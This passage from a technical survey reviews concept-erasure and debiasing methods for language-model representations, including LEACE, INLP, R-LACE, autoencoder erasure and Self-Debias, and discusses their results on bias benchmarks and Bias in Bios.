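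On BERT representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at recognising gender to chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The paper is unclear about whether the first classifier was trained before the edit, though it presumably was. If so, most of the drop in the gap came from giving that classifier edited inputs it hadn't been trained on, and refitting brought much of the gap back even though gender could no longer be recognised linearly.

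### Why INLP removes more than it needs

A year before LEACE, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, had described removal as a game between two players. One chooses a projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions, and the other chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n} L\left(\theta^\top P x_n,\, z_n\right)$$

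Training fits the classifier to minimize the loss and the projection to maximize it. INLP optimizes only the classifier, and doesn't search for the projection that would leave even the best classifier with the highest loss.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that, for linear regression, the direction of the best regressor generally differs from the direction to delete. The best regressor points along $C^{-1}c$, but the direction to delete is $c$, the covariance between the representations and the attribute. In the six-sentence example, INLP's first round removed the regressor's direction, $(1, 0, 0)$. Deleting the direction of $c$, $(1, \tfrac13, 0)$, would have made another round unnecessary.

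Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for classification. The set of orthogonal projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, R-LACE, therefore also allows these averages during training. The enlarged set consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. R-LACE alternates between a gradient step for the classifier and one for the matrix, which it then moves back into the allowed set. In Belrose and colleagues' comparison on BERT, R-LACE came close to LEACE's result but took about a hundred times as long.

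### Equal averages can hide an attribute

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of male and female nurses and surgeons, with these representations:

| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| **Man** | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| **Woman** | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Men and women both average $(0, 0)$, so the representations already guard gender, and LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Any classifier that can multiply, or approximate multiplication as a small neural network can, recovers gender perfectly. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern from logic, in which finding the answer requires both coordinates.

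Gonen and Goldberg object that words corrected by hard debiasing still cluster by gender, which leftover linear information can explain. To hide gender from a linear classifier on the words they clustered, one would have to remove the difference between the average female-leaning word and the average male-leaning word, which can point in a different direction from "she" minus "he". The clusters matched gender so well that these averages probably remained far apart after debiasing. INLP removes this linear information, but a neural network could still recover gender afterwards, so removing more learned directions only partly answers the objection.

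Removing non-linear information as well is much harder. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the R-LACE game to classifiers that use a kernel, a function that compares texts non-linearly. Belrose and colleagues report that protection fitted for one kernel doesn't generalise well to others. They conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the representation.

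### Erasing non-linear information with an autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the projection with a pair of neural networks. An encoder $e$ turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct the representation from the code and the attribute label. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), z) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), z)$$

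HSIC is a kernel-based measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel and unlimited data, is zero only if the code and the attribute are independent. The decoder receives the gender label separately, so the encoder can leave gender out of the code without making reconstruction worse, but it must keep everything else. Users then train classifiers on the code.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code contains no information about the attribute and as much as possible about everything else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute. Biographies violate this assumption because profession and gender are correlated. When they gradually increased such a correlation in a simulation, the attribute stayed unrecoverable, but the code lost more and more of the content correlated with the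 attribute.

They compared the method with Obliviator, the strongest earlier non-linear method in their tests, on the biographies. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. The figures are approximate accuracies of neural networks trained on the edited representations:

| | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no profession labels | 56% | 74% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | 56% | 56% |
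| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |

Without any edit, profession accuracy was about 80%. The autoencoder also did better with newer models, though it did not always remove gender as thoroughly. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, it had 81% profession accuracy, compared with 66–74% for Obliviator, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

The method needs a gender label for every training text. Its training objective does not use profession labels, but Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best combination of task accuracy and leakage. Measuring task accuracy requires profession labels, so these labels influenced the published figures for both this method and Obliviator.

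Classifiers can also miss information that a direct test of independence would find. On the edited representations of two sets of tweets labelled by dialect, such a test never rejected independence in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets each. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples for one set and 10 of 20 for the other. The representations still contained some information about dialect, but the test needed more than 1,000 tweets to detect it.

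### Guarded overall but not among nurses

In the XOR example, a linear classifier restricted to nurses recovers gender perfectly, even though the dataset as a whole is guarded. Among nurses, the second coordinate is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the classifier doesn't need to multiply the coordinates.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that something like this is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are associated. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons. Let $q$ be the share of nurses, $\rho_N$ and $\rho_S$ the shares of women in the two professions, $\mu_N$ and $\mu_S$ their average representations, and $\Omega_N$ and $\Omega_S$ the covariances with gender inside each profession. Then

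$$\Omega = q\,\Omega_N + (1-q)\,\Omega_S + q(1-q)(\rho_N - \rho_S)(\mu_N - \mu_S)$$

Guardedness makes the left-hand side zero. If a larger share of nurses than surgeons are women, and the two professions still have different average representations, the last term is non-zero. At least one of the first two terms must then be non-zero to cancel it, so gender remains linearly detectable within at least one profession. Avoiding this would require giving both professions the same average representation, which would destroy the linear information that the task needs.

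Suppose half the people are nurses, 90% of nurses are women, and 10% of surgeons are. An ideal score would be 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. Women would then average 0.9 and men 0.1, which guardedness forbids. If the difference between nurses and surgeons has to stay at 1 for both genders, women's scores must be 0.8 lower than men's within each profession:

| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
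| **Man** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Woman** | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Both genders now have an average score of 0.1. But the score differs between men and women within each profession, and it barely separates female nurses from male surgeons, who together make up 90% of the data. Before the edit, a biased classifier would probably have scored female nurses higher than male nurses, so a shift in the opposite direction can reduce the TPR gap at first, but the guarantee doesn't prevent the shift from going too far and reversing the gap.

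He and colleagues tested this on images rather than text. They used four vision models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in every model LEACE left the targeted attribute detectable within task classes. In chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. An attacker who saw only the edited representations was worse at detecting the tube than someone guessing from the diagnosis alone. A standard audit would therefore have passed the representations, even though the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

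The conflict comes from the goal of equal overall averages, so a better algorithm with the same goal doesn't resolve it. The conflict also affects SPLINCE, a variant designed to preserve the covariance with the task label. He et al. instead propose removing $\Omega_N$ and $\Omega_S$ and keeping the last term. That requires task labels and attribute labels for the same examples, which a task-agnostic method doesn't have.

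### When a failed probe means little

Researchers usually check for an attribute by training a *probe*, a classifier used only to test whether the attribute can be recovered from the representations. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that a probe's score depends heavily on the texts used. In their model, only a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a marker of the attribute, such as "man" or "woman". The representations of marked texts form two clusters, one for each group, separated by a distance $s$ measured relative to their spread. Unmarked texts have random labels, and their representations lie midway between the clusters.

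They measure the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, with 0.5 for guessing. The best possible value is

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts have a marker, one does, or neither does. If the clusters are far apart, both values of $\Phi$ are close to 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the AUC is then at most $0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755$, however clearly the model distinguishes the groups.

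Hai and Li tested six models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, on gender, race, religion and age. The probe AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases when the matched sentences all contained a marker, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when 30% of the texts did. Non-linear probes did worse on average because there were too few texts to train them well. With 300 texts, a probe needs markers in at least 5–6% of them to reliably detect anything. Below that, an AUC near 0.5 is weak evidence about the model.

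Curvature can also provably limit a linear probe. If representations lie on a curved surface, the probe can use only the straight-line distance between groups, which can be much shorter than the distance along the surface. The formula for this limit worked on simulated spheres, but the curvature estimates were too imprecise to apply it numerically to language models.

Hai and Li trained a gender probe only on sentences with explicit gender markers, then applied it to sentences that described a "person" or "individual" in a stereotypically male or female occupation. It distinguished the two kinds of occupation with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. The direction for explicit gender words, the kind found in word lists, therefore carries part of the stereotype, and removing it should remove that part. A probe trained directly on the occupation sentences reached an AUC of 1.000, which suggests that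 other directions carry more of the stereotype. But that figure may be inflated. There were only 16 occupations, and the cross-validation held out combinations of occupation and sentence frame rather than whole occupations, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise each job title.

### Later layers and other texts

The guarantee applies only to the representations at the point of the edit. If a model's next layer can approximate the product of the two coordinates in the XOR example, gender becomes linearly recoverable again one layer later. Every layer can be edited, but the edits can't be fitted separately on the original model, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the edited vectors, and repeat.

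Belrose and colleagues tested *concept scrubbing* on parts of speech, which language models rely on heavily. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A model that used only word frequencies would score 2.90. Small differences between edits evidently add up over many layers. Belrose and colleagues have not shown that scrubbing a narrower concept changes a model's behaviour as intended, and they list this as future work.

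The guarantee also applies only to the texts and labels used to fit the edit. A fully trained logistic regression scores exactly 0.5 on those texts by construction, so, as He and colleagues point out, that score provides no evidence about new texts. With new texts from the same source, sampling error leaves a small difference between the group averages. The square of this difference is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of texts, so four times as many texts halve the difference.

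More data from the same source doesn't help if the task involves a different kind of text. Suppose someone fits $P$ on Wikipedia sentences labelled by a word list and uses it on biographies. The biographies' representations have their own cross-covariance with gender, $\Omega'$, and the edit guards gender there only if $P\Omega' = 0$. If $P$ removes a single direction, this requires the difference between the average representations of male and female biographies to lie exactly along that direction.

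Removing a direction close to the right one can still leave much of the bias in place. Dev and colleagues' two estimates of the gender direction in GloVe had a cosine similarity of 0.76. If the directions for Wikipedia and for biographies were equally similar, an orthogonal projection fitted on Wikipedia would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.76^2} \approx 65\%$ of the difference between the gender averages in the biographies. Removing more directions makes it more likely that the right one is among them, which favors INLP's extra rounds when the later task is unknown. LEACE's removal of fewer directions is an advantage only if the data used to fit it resemble the data it is later applied to.

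## Results on bias benchmarks for pre-trained models

A projection can achieve linear guardedness on the texts used to fit it and still change little elsewhere, so researchers also test corrected models on separate benchmarks. In the main controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues applied five debiasing techniques to four models for three attributes. They measured bias with SEAT, which compares sentence vectors, and with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to words. All three are intrinsic measures, so their scores may not predict how a model behaves in a task.

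### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), crowdworkers in the United States wrote short contexts, each with three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, and the language modelling score is how often it ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one.

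*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) also used American crowdworkers, but varied the group instead of the description. One pair is "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and "People who live in mansions are alcoholics". The dataset has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence.

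The target on both benchmarks is 50%, because a model with no systematic preference would choose the stereotype and the anti-stereotype equally often. A score of 30% is as far from the target as 70%, but it means the model prefers anti-stereotypes. The target is debatable for some items. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of "The chef made ___ food", where a good language model should prefer "delicious", which counts as the stereotype, to "disgusting", which counts as the anti-stereotype.

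CrowS-Pairs results also seem to depend substantially on the scoring method. "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua", so a model may give it a higher probability for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Nangia and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the words the two sentences share, given the words that differ. Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities of the differing words instead, because of concerns that the original score depends on poorly calibrated probabilities. This brings back the problem of word frequency. BERT scored 71.4 for religion and 58.1 for race in the original paper, and 62.86 and 62.33 in Meade and colleagues' comparison.

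### Gender improved more reliably than race or religion

Of the five techniques, INLP and SentenceDebias are projections fitted on Wikipedia sentences. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and Dropout train the model further. CDA uses text with swapped attribute words, while Dropout randomly switches off more of the network than usual, which may stop the model from learning unwanted associations. Self-Debias changes only the model's word probabilities.

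Projection worked best for reducing gender bias in BERT. INLP reduced the average absolute SEAT effect from 0.620 to 0.204, and SentenceDebias reduced it to 0.434. CDA and Dropout increased it. On CrowS-Pairs, INLP moved BERT's gender score from 57.25 to 51.15, very close to the target of 50. RoBERTa's SEAT effect fell much less, from 0.940 to 0.823 with INLP and 0.846 with SentenceDebias. GPT-2 showed no statistically significant gender bias on SEAT before debiasing, so the test could not show an improvement. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test.

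The table gives the stereotype scores, with StereoSet first and CrowS-Pairs second:

| StereoSet / CrowS-Pairs | Uncorrected | INLP | SentenceDebias | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.28 / 57.25 | 57.25 / 51.15 | 59.37 / 52.29 | 59.34 / 52.29 |
| BERT, race | 57.03 / 62.33 | 57.29 / 67.96 | 57.78 / 62.72 | 54.30 / 56.70 |
| BERT, religion | 59.70 / 62.86 | 60.31 / 60.95 | 58.73 / 63.81 | 57.26 / 56.19 |
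| GPT-2, gender | 62.65 / 56.87 | 60.17 / 53.44 | 56.05 / 56.11 | 60.84 / 56.11 |
| GPT-2, race | 58.90 / 59.69 | 58.96 / 59.69 | 56.43 / 55.43 | 57.33 / 53.29 |
| GPT-2, religion | 63.26 / 62.86 | 63.95 / 61.90 | 59.62 / 35.24 | 60.45 / 58.10 |

INLP worsened BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.33 to 67.96, a net change of about 29 sentence pairs. The same corrected model's race score on StereoSet hardly changed.

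SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's religion score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.86 to 35.24, leaving it slightly further from the target of 50 than before. The same correction improved the score on StereoSet. It also lowered the CrowS-Pairs religion scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT to 40.95 and 25.71. These large drops may come from the scoring. Many religion pairs differ only in a word such as "Jews" or "Christians". If the projection makes "Christians" more probable in every context, the score falls sharply even if the model's associations between religions and traits stay the same. Nangia and colleagues' original scoring would better test whether those associations changed, because it conditions on the group word.

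With four models and three attributes, each technique has twelve chances to improve on each benchmark. The next table counts how often the score moved closer to the target:

| Improved cases out of 12 | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| SentenceDebias | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| CDA | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Dropout | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Self-Debias | not applicable | 11 | 11 |

Overall, the two projection methods did only modestly better than chance, since changing scores at random would improve about six cases in twelve. They improved all eight cases for gender on StereoSet but only three of eight for race. The counts don't reflect the size of each change, and the twelve cases aren't independent, but the results make it hard to call either method reliable beyond gender.

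### Self-Debias

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, proposed a method that needs no word list, no training data and no change to the model's parameters. It runs the model twice on each input $x$. The first run is normal. In the second, a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:" comes before the input, which encourages the model to produce biased text. Write $x_b$ for the input with this prompt. For each possible next word $w$, the method computes

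$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid x_b)$$

If the prompt makes a word more probable, $\Delta(w)$ is negative, and the method reduces that word's probability in the normal output. For example, if "nurse" has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.16 after the prompt, then $\Delta = -0.06$, and the method makes "nurse" less likely. It does not penalise words that the prompt makes less probable. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one.

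Self-Debias was the most consistent technique in Meade and colleagues' comparison. On each benchmark, it failed only for gender bias in ALBERT, where the StereoSet score rose from 59.93 to 61.52 and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 48.09 to 45.04. But its improvements were often small. For gender bias in GPT-2, it lowered the StereoSet score by 1.81 points, while SentenceDebias lowered it by 6.59.

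It is less clear why Self-Debias works so well on small models. Schick and colleagues asked models whether texts contained each of six undesirable attributes, such as threats and profanity. The largest version of GPT-2 was right 72.7% of the time on average, but the smallest did no better than chance on any attribute. Yet when Meade and colleagues applied Self-Debias to the smallest version, its scores improved for all three types of bias. A prompt may shift word probabilities in a useful way even when the model can't answer a direct question about bias. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated prompt of the same length would help show whether the improvement comes from a more general effect of prompting.

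Self-Debias can't always replace projection because it doesn't change the representations. SEAT therefore can't measure its effect, and a classifier trained on those representations doesn't benefit from it.

### The cost to language modelling

Meade and colleagues also measured *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is, roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. For BERT, which predicts hidden words instead of the next one, they used a similar measure called pseudo-perplexity. They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. These are the results for the gender corrections:

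| | Uncorrected | INLP | SentenceDebias | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 30.2 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 31.9 |
| GPT-2 language modelling score | 91.0 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2 GLUE average | 73.0 | 73.1 | 72.6 | not applicable |
| BERT pseudo-perplexity | 4.47 | 6.15 | 4.48 | 5.49 |
| BERT language modelling score | 84.2 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| BERT GLUE average | 77.7 | 76.8 | 77.8 | not applicable |

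SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but left BERT's almost unchanged. INLP made both models worse at predicting text. GLUE scores barely changed. INLP lowered BERT's score by about one point, but this drop comes from a single task, WNLI. Uncorrected BERT scored 43.7% on that task, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the INLP version scored 32.9%. On the other eight tasks, the INLP version did slightly better on average than uncorrected BERT.

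Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task needs, even if the correction removed it. In the MABEL paper, He and colleagues found a larger drop for SentenceDebias, from 81.8 to 79.4 on their selection of GLUE tasks, so the size of the drop may depend on how the correction and the fine-tuning are implemented.

### Why a random model gets a perfect stereotype score

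A model that chose at random between the stereotype and the anti-stereotype would score 50% on both benchmarks. Meade and colleagues point out that a correction can therefore improve the stereotype score by damaging the model. Better language models also seem to have worse stereotype scores. Nadeem and colleagues found that the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 had language modelling scores of 83.6, 85.9 and 88.3, and stereotype scores of 56.4, 58.2 and 60.1.

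FairFil, a filter trained on top of BERT to make its sentence representations fairer, is an extreme example of debiasing that damages language modelling. In He and colleagues' reimplementation, its StereoSet stereotype score for gender was 50.93, close to the ideal of 50. But its language modelling score, which measures how often a model prefers sensible words to absurd ones, was 44.85, below the 50 expected from guessing.

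He and colleagues explain that FairFil's training doesn't include the part of BERT that turns representations into word probabilities, so that part no longer matches the representations. When they removed the word-prediction objective from the training of their own method, MABEL, its stereotype score improved from 56.2 to 51.1 while its language modelling score fell from 84.6 to 55.8. FairFil's representations were still useful, since the model averaged 80.9 on GLUE after fine-tuning, compared with 81.8 for BERT. FairFil's stereotype score of 50.93 is therefore very weak evidence of how fair its representations are.

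A rough calculation can help distinguish damage to the model from a real reduction in bias. If a correction made the model answer a share $r$ of items at random, the stereotype score and the language modelling score would each lose a share $r$ of their distance from 50.

Applying CDA to ALBERT for gender lowered the language modelling score from 89.77 to 77.11, which is 32% of the way to 50, the score for random answers. That much random answering would by itself lower the stereotype score from 59.93 to about 56.8. The actual score was 55.85, so worse language modelling could explain about three quarters of the improvement. INLP gave more encouraging results on RoBERTa, where the stereotype score fell from 66.32 to 60.82, a third of the way to 50, while the language modelling score fell only from 88.93 to 88.23. For INLP on BERT, random answers could explain about a third of the improvement.

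This calculation probably underestimates the effect of damage. The choice between "soft" and "determined" is closer than the choice between "soft" and "fish", so a slightly damaged model would start to choose at random between the first two while still rejecting "fish".

Nadeem and colleagues try to address the problem by combining the two scores. With $L$ for the language modelling score and $S$ for the stereotype score, their combined score is

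$$\mathrm{ICAT} = L \cdot \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

On ICAT, an ideal model scores 100, a fully stereotyped one 0, and a random one 50. FairFil scores 44.01. For gender in GPT-2, the scores above give an ICAT of 68.0 without correction, 73.0 with INLP and 76.9 with SentenceDebias, even though SentenceDebias more than doubled perplexity. INLP improved GPT-2's language modelling score while raising perplexity by 41%. A model can rank "soft" above "fish" and still be much worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is worth reporting separately.

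### Small samples and unstable scores

CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs for religion. With that many pairs, a model choosing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so BERT's uncorrected score of 62.86 is only just outside the range. INLP improves it to 60.95, a net change of two sentence pairs. For the 262 gender pairs, the range is about 44% to 56%, so BERT's starting score of 57.25 is not far from chance either.

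Scores also vary between models that should be equivalent. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained BERT from scratch five times with identical settings except for the random seed. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the stereotype scores for the base version:

| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 59.1 ± 0.7 |
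| Race | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 54.8 ± 1.1 |
| Religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 51.8 ± 2.8 |

The models strongly preferred stereotypes about religion on CrowS-Pairs but showed almost no such preference on StereoSet. On many individual items, the five models split three to two. SEAT results were also unstable, with some effects changing sign between runs. After fine-tuning, however, the models performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, and their accuracy on film-review sentiment varied by only 0.3 points.

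These standard deviations limit how far one can generalise from a single copy of BERT. They don't measure the uncertainty of a correction's effect on that copy, because the scores before and after come from the same copy. INLP's 5.63-point increase on race is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, so another copy might respond quite differently. Aribandi and colleagues recommend restricting conclusions to the copy tested. Meade and colleagues report repeated runs only for the two techniques that involve further training, and it would be useful to test both projection methods on several copies too.

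### What the items leave out

Some items don't isolate a stereotype. Nangia and colleagues found 23 pairs in their own dataset, CrowS-Pairs, like "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", where a model's preference reveals little. In another pair, a horse rears as its rider looks at members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the rider is called either DeShawn or Hunter. Expecting a Black rider to be more alarmed isn't obviously a bias to remove. Nangia and colleagues also had crowdworkers re-examine 100 items from each benchmark, and the workers judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items valid but only 62% of the StereoSet ones. An independent check would be more convincing, since Nangia and colleagues were comparing their own benchmark with another.

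Both datasets reflect stereotypes familiar to American crowdworkers. Yogarajan, Dobbie and Gouk (2023), in *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, examine Meade and colleagues' approach from the perspective of Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand. When they prompted GPT-2 with "Two brown Māori men", it continued with a story about an arrest. The benchmarks would not detect this association, and the race word list, with triples such as black/white/asian, would not target it. Yogarajan and colleagues suggest triples such as Māori/European/Asian, but acknowledge that measuring the effect would require a new dataset annotated by experts. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the short, isolated sentences of CrowS-Pairs can't capture bias that develops over a longer text.

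Even a reliable score of 50% wouldn't show that bias is absent, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. Nadeem and colleagues combined several models and found stereotype scores of 77.8 for "mother" and 52.8 for "grandfather", although both terms belong to the gender category. A category with one term at 75 and another at 25 would average 50. The score also doesn't measure the strength of each preference. A model that assigns the stereotype a slightly higher probability counts the same as one that makes it a thousand times more likely, so a projection could greatly weaken a preference without changing the score.

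Meade and colleagues tested each corrected model only on the attribute they had targeted, so their results can't show whether reducing gender bias made racial bias worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* tested for such side effects in ten models, using four other techniques, including prompting and changes to internal activations. Reducing one kind of bias on StereoSet often affected others, and sometimes made the model more biased or less coherent overall. Projection may have similar side effects.

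### Larger and newer models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, ran INLP and SentenceDebias on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity on Wikipedia text changed as follows:

| GPT-2 version | Uncorrected | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Medium | 18.5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 157.6 |
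| Large | 16.4 | 21.1 | 16.5 |
| XL | 14.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 |

The corrections destroyed the small model's ability to predict text but did little harm to the two largest models. Meade and colleagues found much smaller increases in the small model's perplexity, to 42.5 and 65.5, so the implementation clearly matters. They ran only ten rounds of INLP on GPT-2, so a different number of rounds could explain part of the discrepancy for INLP, but not for SentenceDebias.

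The benefits are less clear than the reduction in drawbacks. On StereoSet items about gender and occupation, INLP moved the large model's stereotype score away from the target of 50, from 52.08 to 55.32, but moved the XL model's closer, from 55.10 to 53.20. Most of Liu and colleagues' language modelling scores are multiples of 1/57, which suggests that they tested only 57 items. If so, a difference of two or three points reflects a change in no more than one or two items.

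More recent papers mainly use projection as a baseline. *BiasEdit* (2025) compares editing a model's weights with INLP, SentenceDebias, Self-Debias and CDA, and its experiments include Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral. *DebiasRAG* (2026), which uses retrieved text to reduce bias, includes SentenceDebias and Self-Debias as baselines on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) still tests Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but the eleven earlier methods it compares include neither INLP nor SentenceDebias.

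The tests have also changed. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) notes that researchers designed and tested the older methods, including projection, mainly for models that assign probabilities to text, whereas newer work evaluates the responses of chat models. *Debias It Yourself* adds multiple-choice questions and open-ended generation to the two older benchmarks. A chat model can give "soft" and "determined" equal probability in a fixed sentence and still produce a stereotyped answer when a user asks for advice.

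## Comparison with task-specific methods on downstream tasks

StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT test a model before it is applied to a downstream task. Testing whether a correction fitted on general text can replace one fitted on a task's own data requires comparing the decisions made with each correction. Researchers have made that comparison mostly on Bias in Bios, where a classifier predicts professions from biographies, and mostly with BERT.

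### How INLP works with task data

Ravfogel and colleagues describe how to use INLP when labelled data for a task already exist. They treat a classifier as an encoder followed by a single linear layer, and correct the vectors that pass from one to the other:

1. Train the whole network to predict the task label.
2. Run INLP on the encoder's output, using attribute labels for the same texts.
3. Freeze the encoder and refit the linear layer on the projected vectors.

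Refitting lets the linear layer adjust to vectors that have lost some of their directions. Ravfogel and colleagues aim for a classifier that is oblivious to gender. They note that this doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates for men and women, although the gap shrank in their experiments.

In each round of step 2, INLP picks one profession at random and trains its gender classifier only on biographies from that profession. A gender classifier trained on all the biographies could do well by recognising nurses, since most nurses are women, and INLP would then delete a direction that is useful for predicting profession. Recognising nurses doesn't help when all the biographies are of nurses, so the classifier has to find what distinguishes the men from the women.

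For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues skipped step 1. They left BERT as it was and trained only a logistic regression on its vectors. They also tried two simpler representations, the sum of a biography's word vectors and a plain count of its words. The table gives results before and after INLP:

| | Accuracy (%) | Root-mean-square TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
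| BERT | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| Word vectors | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| Word counts | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |

The last column is the correlation, across the 28 professions, between women's share of a profession and the TPR gap in women's favour. A value near 1 means that the classifier favours women most in the professions where they are most common. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies and still measured a correlation of 0.71 using word vectors. INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425 without removing any names or pronouns. For BERT, *LEACE* reports a similar fall, from 0.867 to 0.392.

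INLP roughly halved the TPR gap with BERT but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. With word counts, accuracy rose, and we can see which words the projection affected. The weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, though some of the other words whose weights changed a lot had no obvious connection with gender.

### When the attribute predicts the answer

Removing a bias direction reduces task performance more when the attribute and the task label are strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with a classifier that distinguishes happy tweets from sad ones, built on DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. Their data had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers in African-American English and Standard American English. They varied only the share of happy tweets written in African-American English. When that share was 80%, for example, the share among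 sad tweets was 20%.

| African-American English among happy tweets | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Without INLP, accuracy rises with the imbalance, presumably because dialect becomes a useful clue to the label. Removing only that clue should bring accuracy back to about 0.76, its level when dialect doesn't help. At 80% it fell to 0.67, so INLP must have removed information about sentiment too. Each round used tweets of a single sentiment, so working within one class at a time doesn't fully protect the information the task needs.

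### Fine-tuned and frozen encoders

In the MABEL paper, He and colleagues compare task-agnostic and task-specific methods on Bias in Bios. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the root-mean-square TPR gap. The first column shows their main comparison, and the second shows a separate test in which they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top.

| Accuracy / TPR gap | Main comparison | Frozen encoder |
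|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 84.14 / 0.144 | 79.63 / 0.200 |
| SentenceDebias | 83.56 / 0.144 | 75.55 / 0.195 |
| Context-Debias | 83.67 / 0.137 | 78.27 / 0.214 |
| FairFil | 83.18 / 0.142 | 74.69 / 0.225 |
| MABEL | 84.85 / 0.132 | 80.98 / 0.159 |
| INLP (task-specific) | 70.50 / 0.067 | 72.36 / 0.069 |
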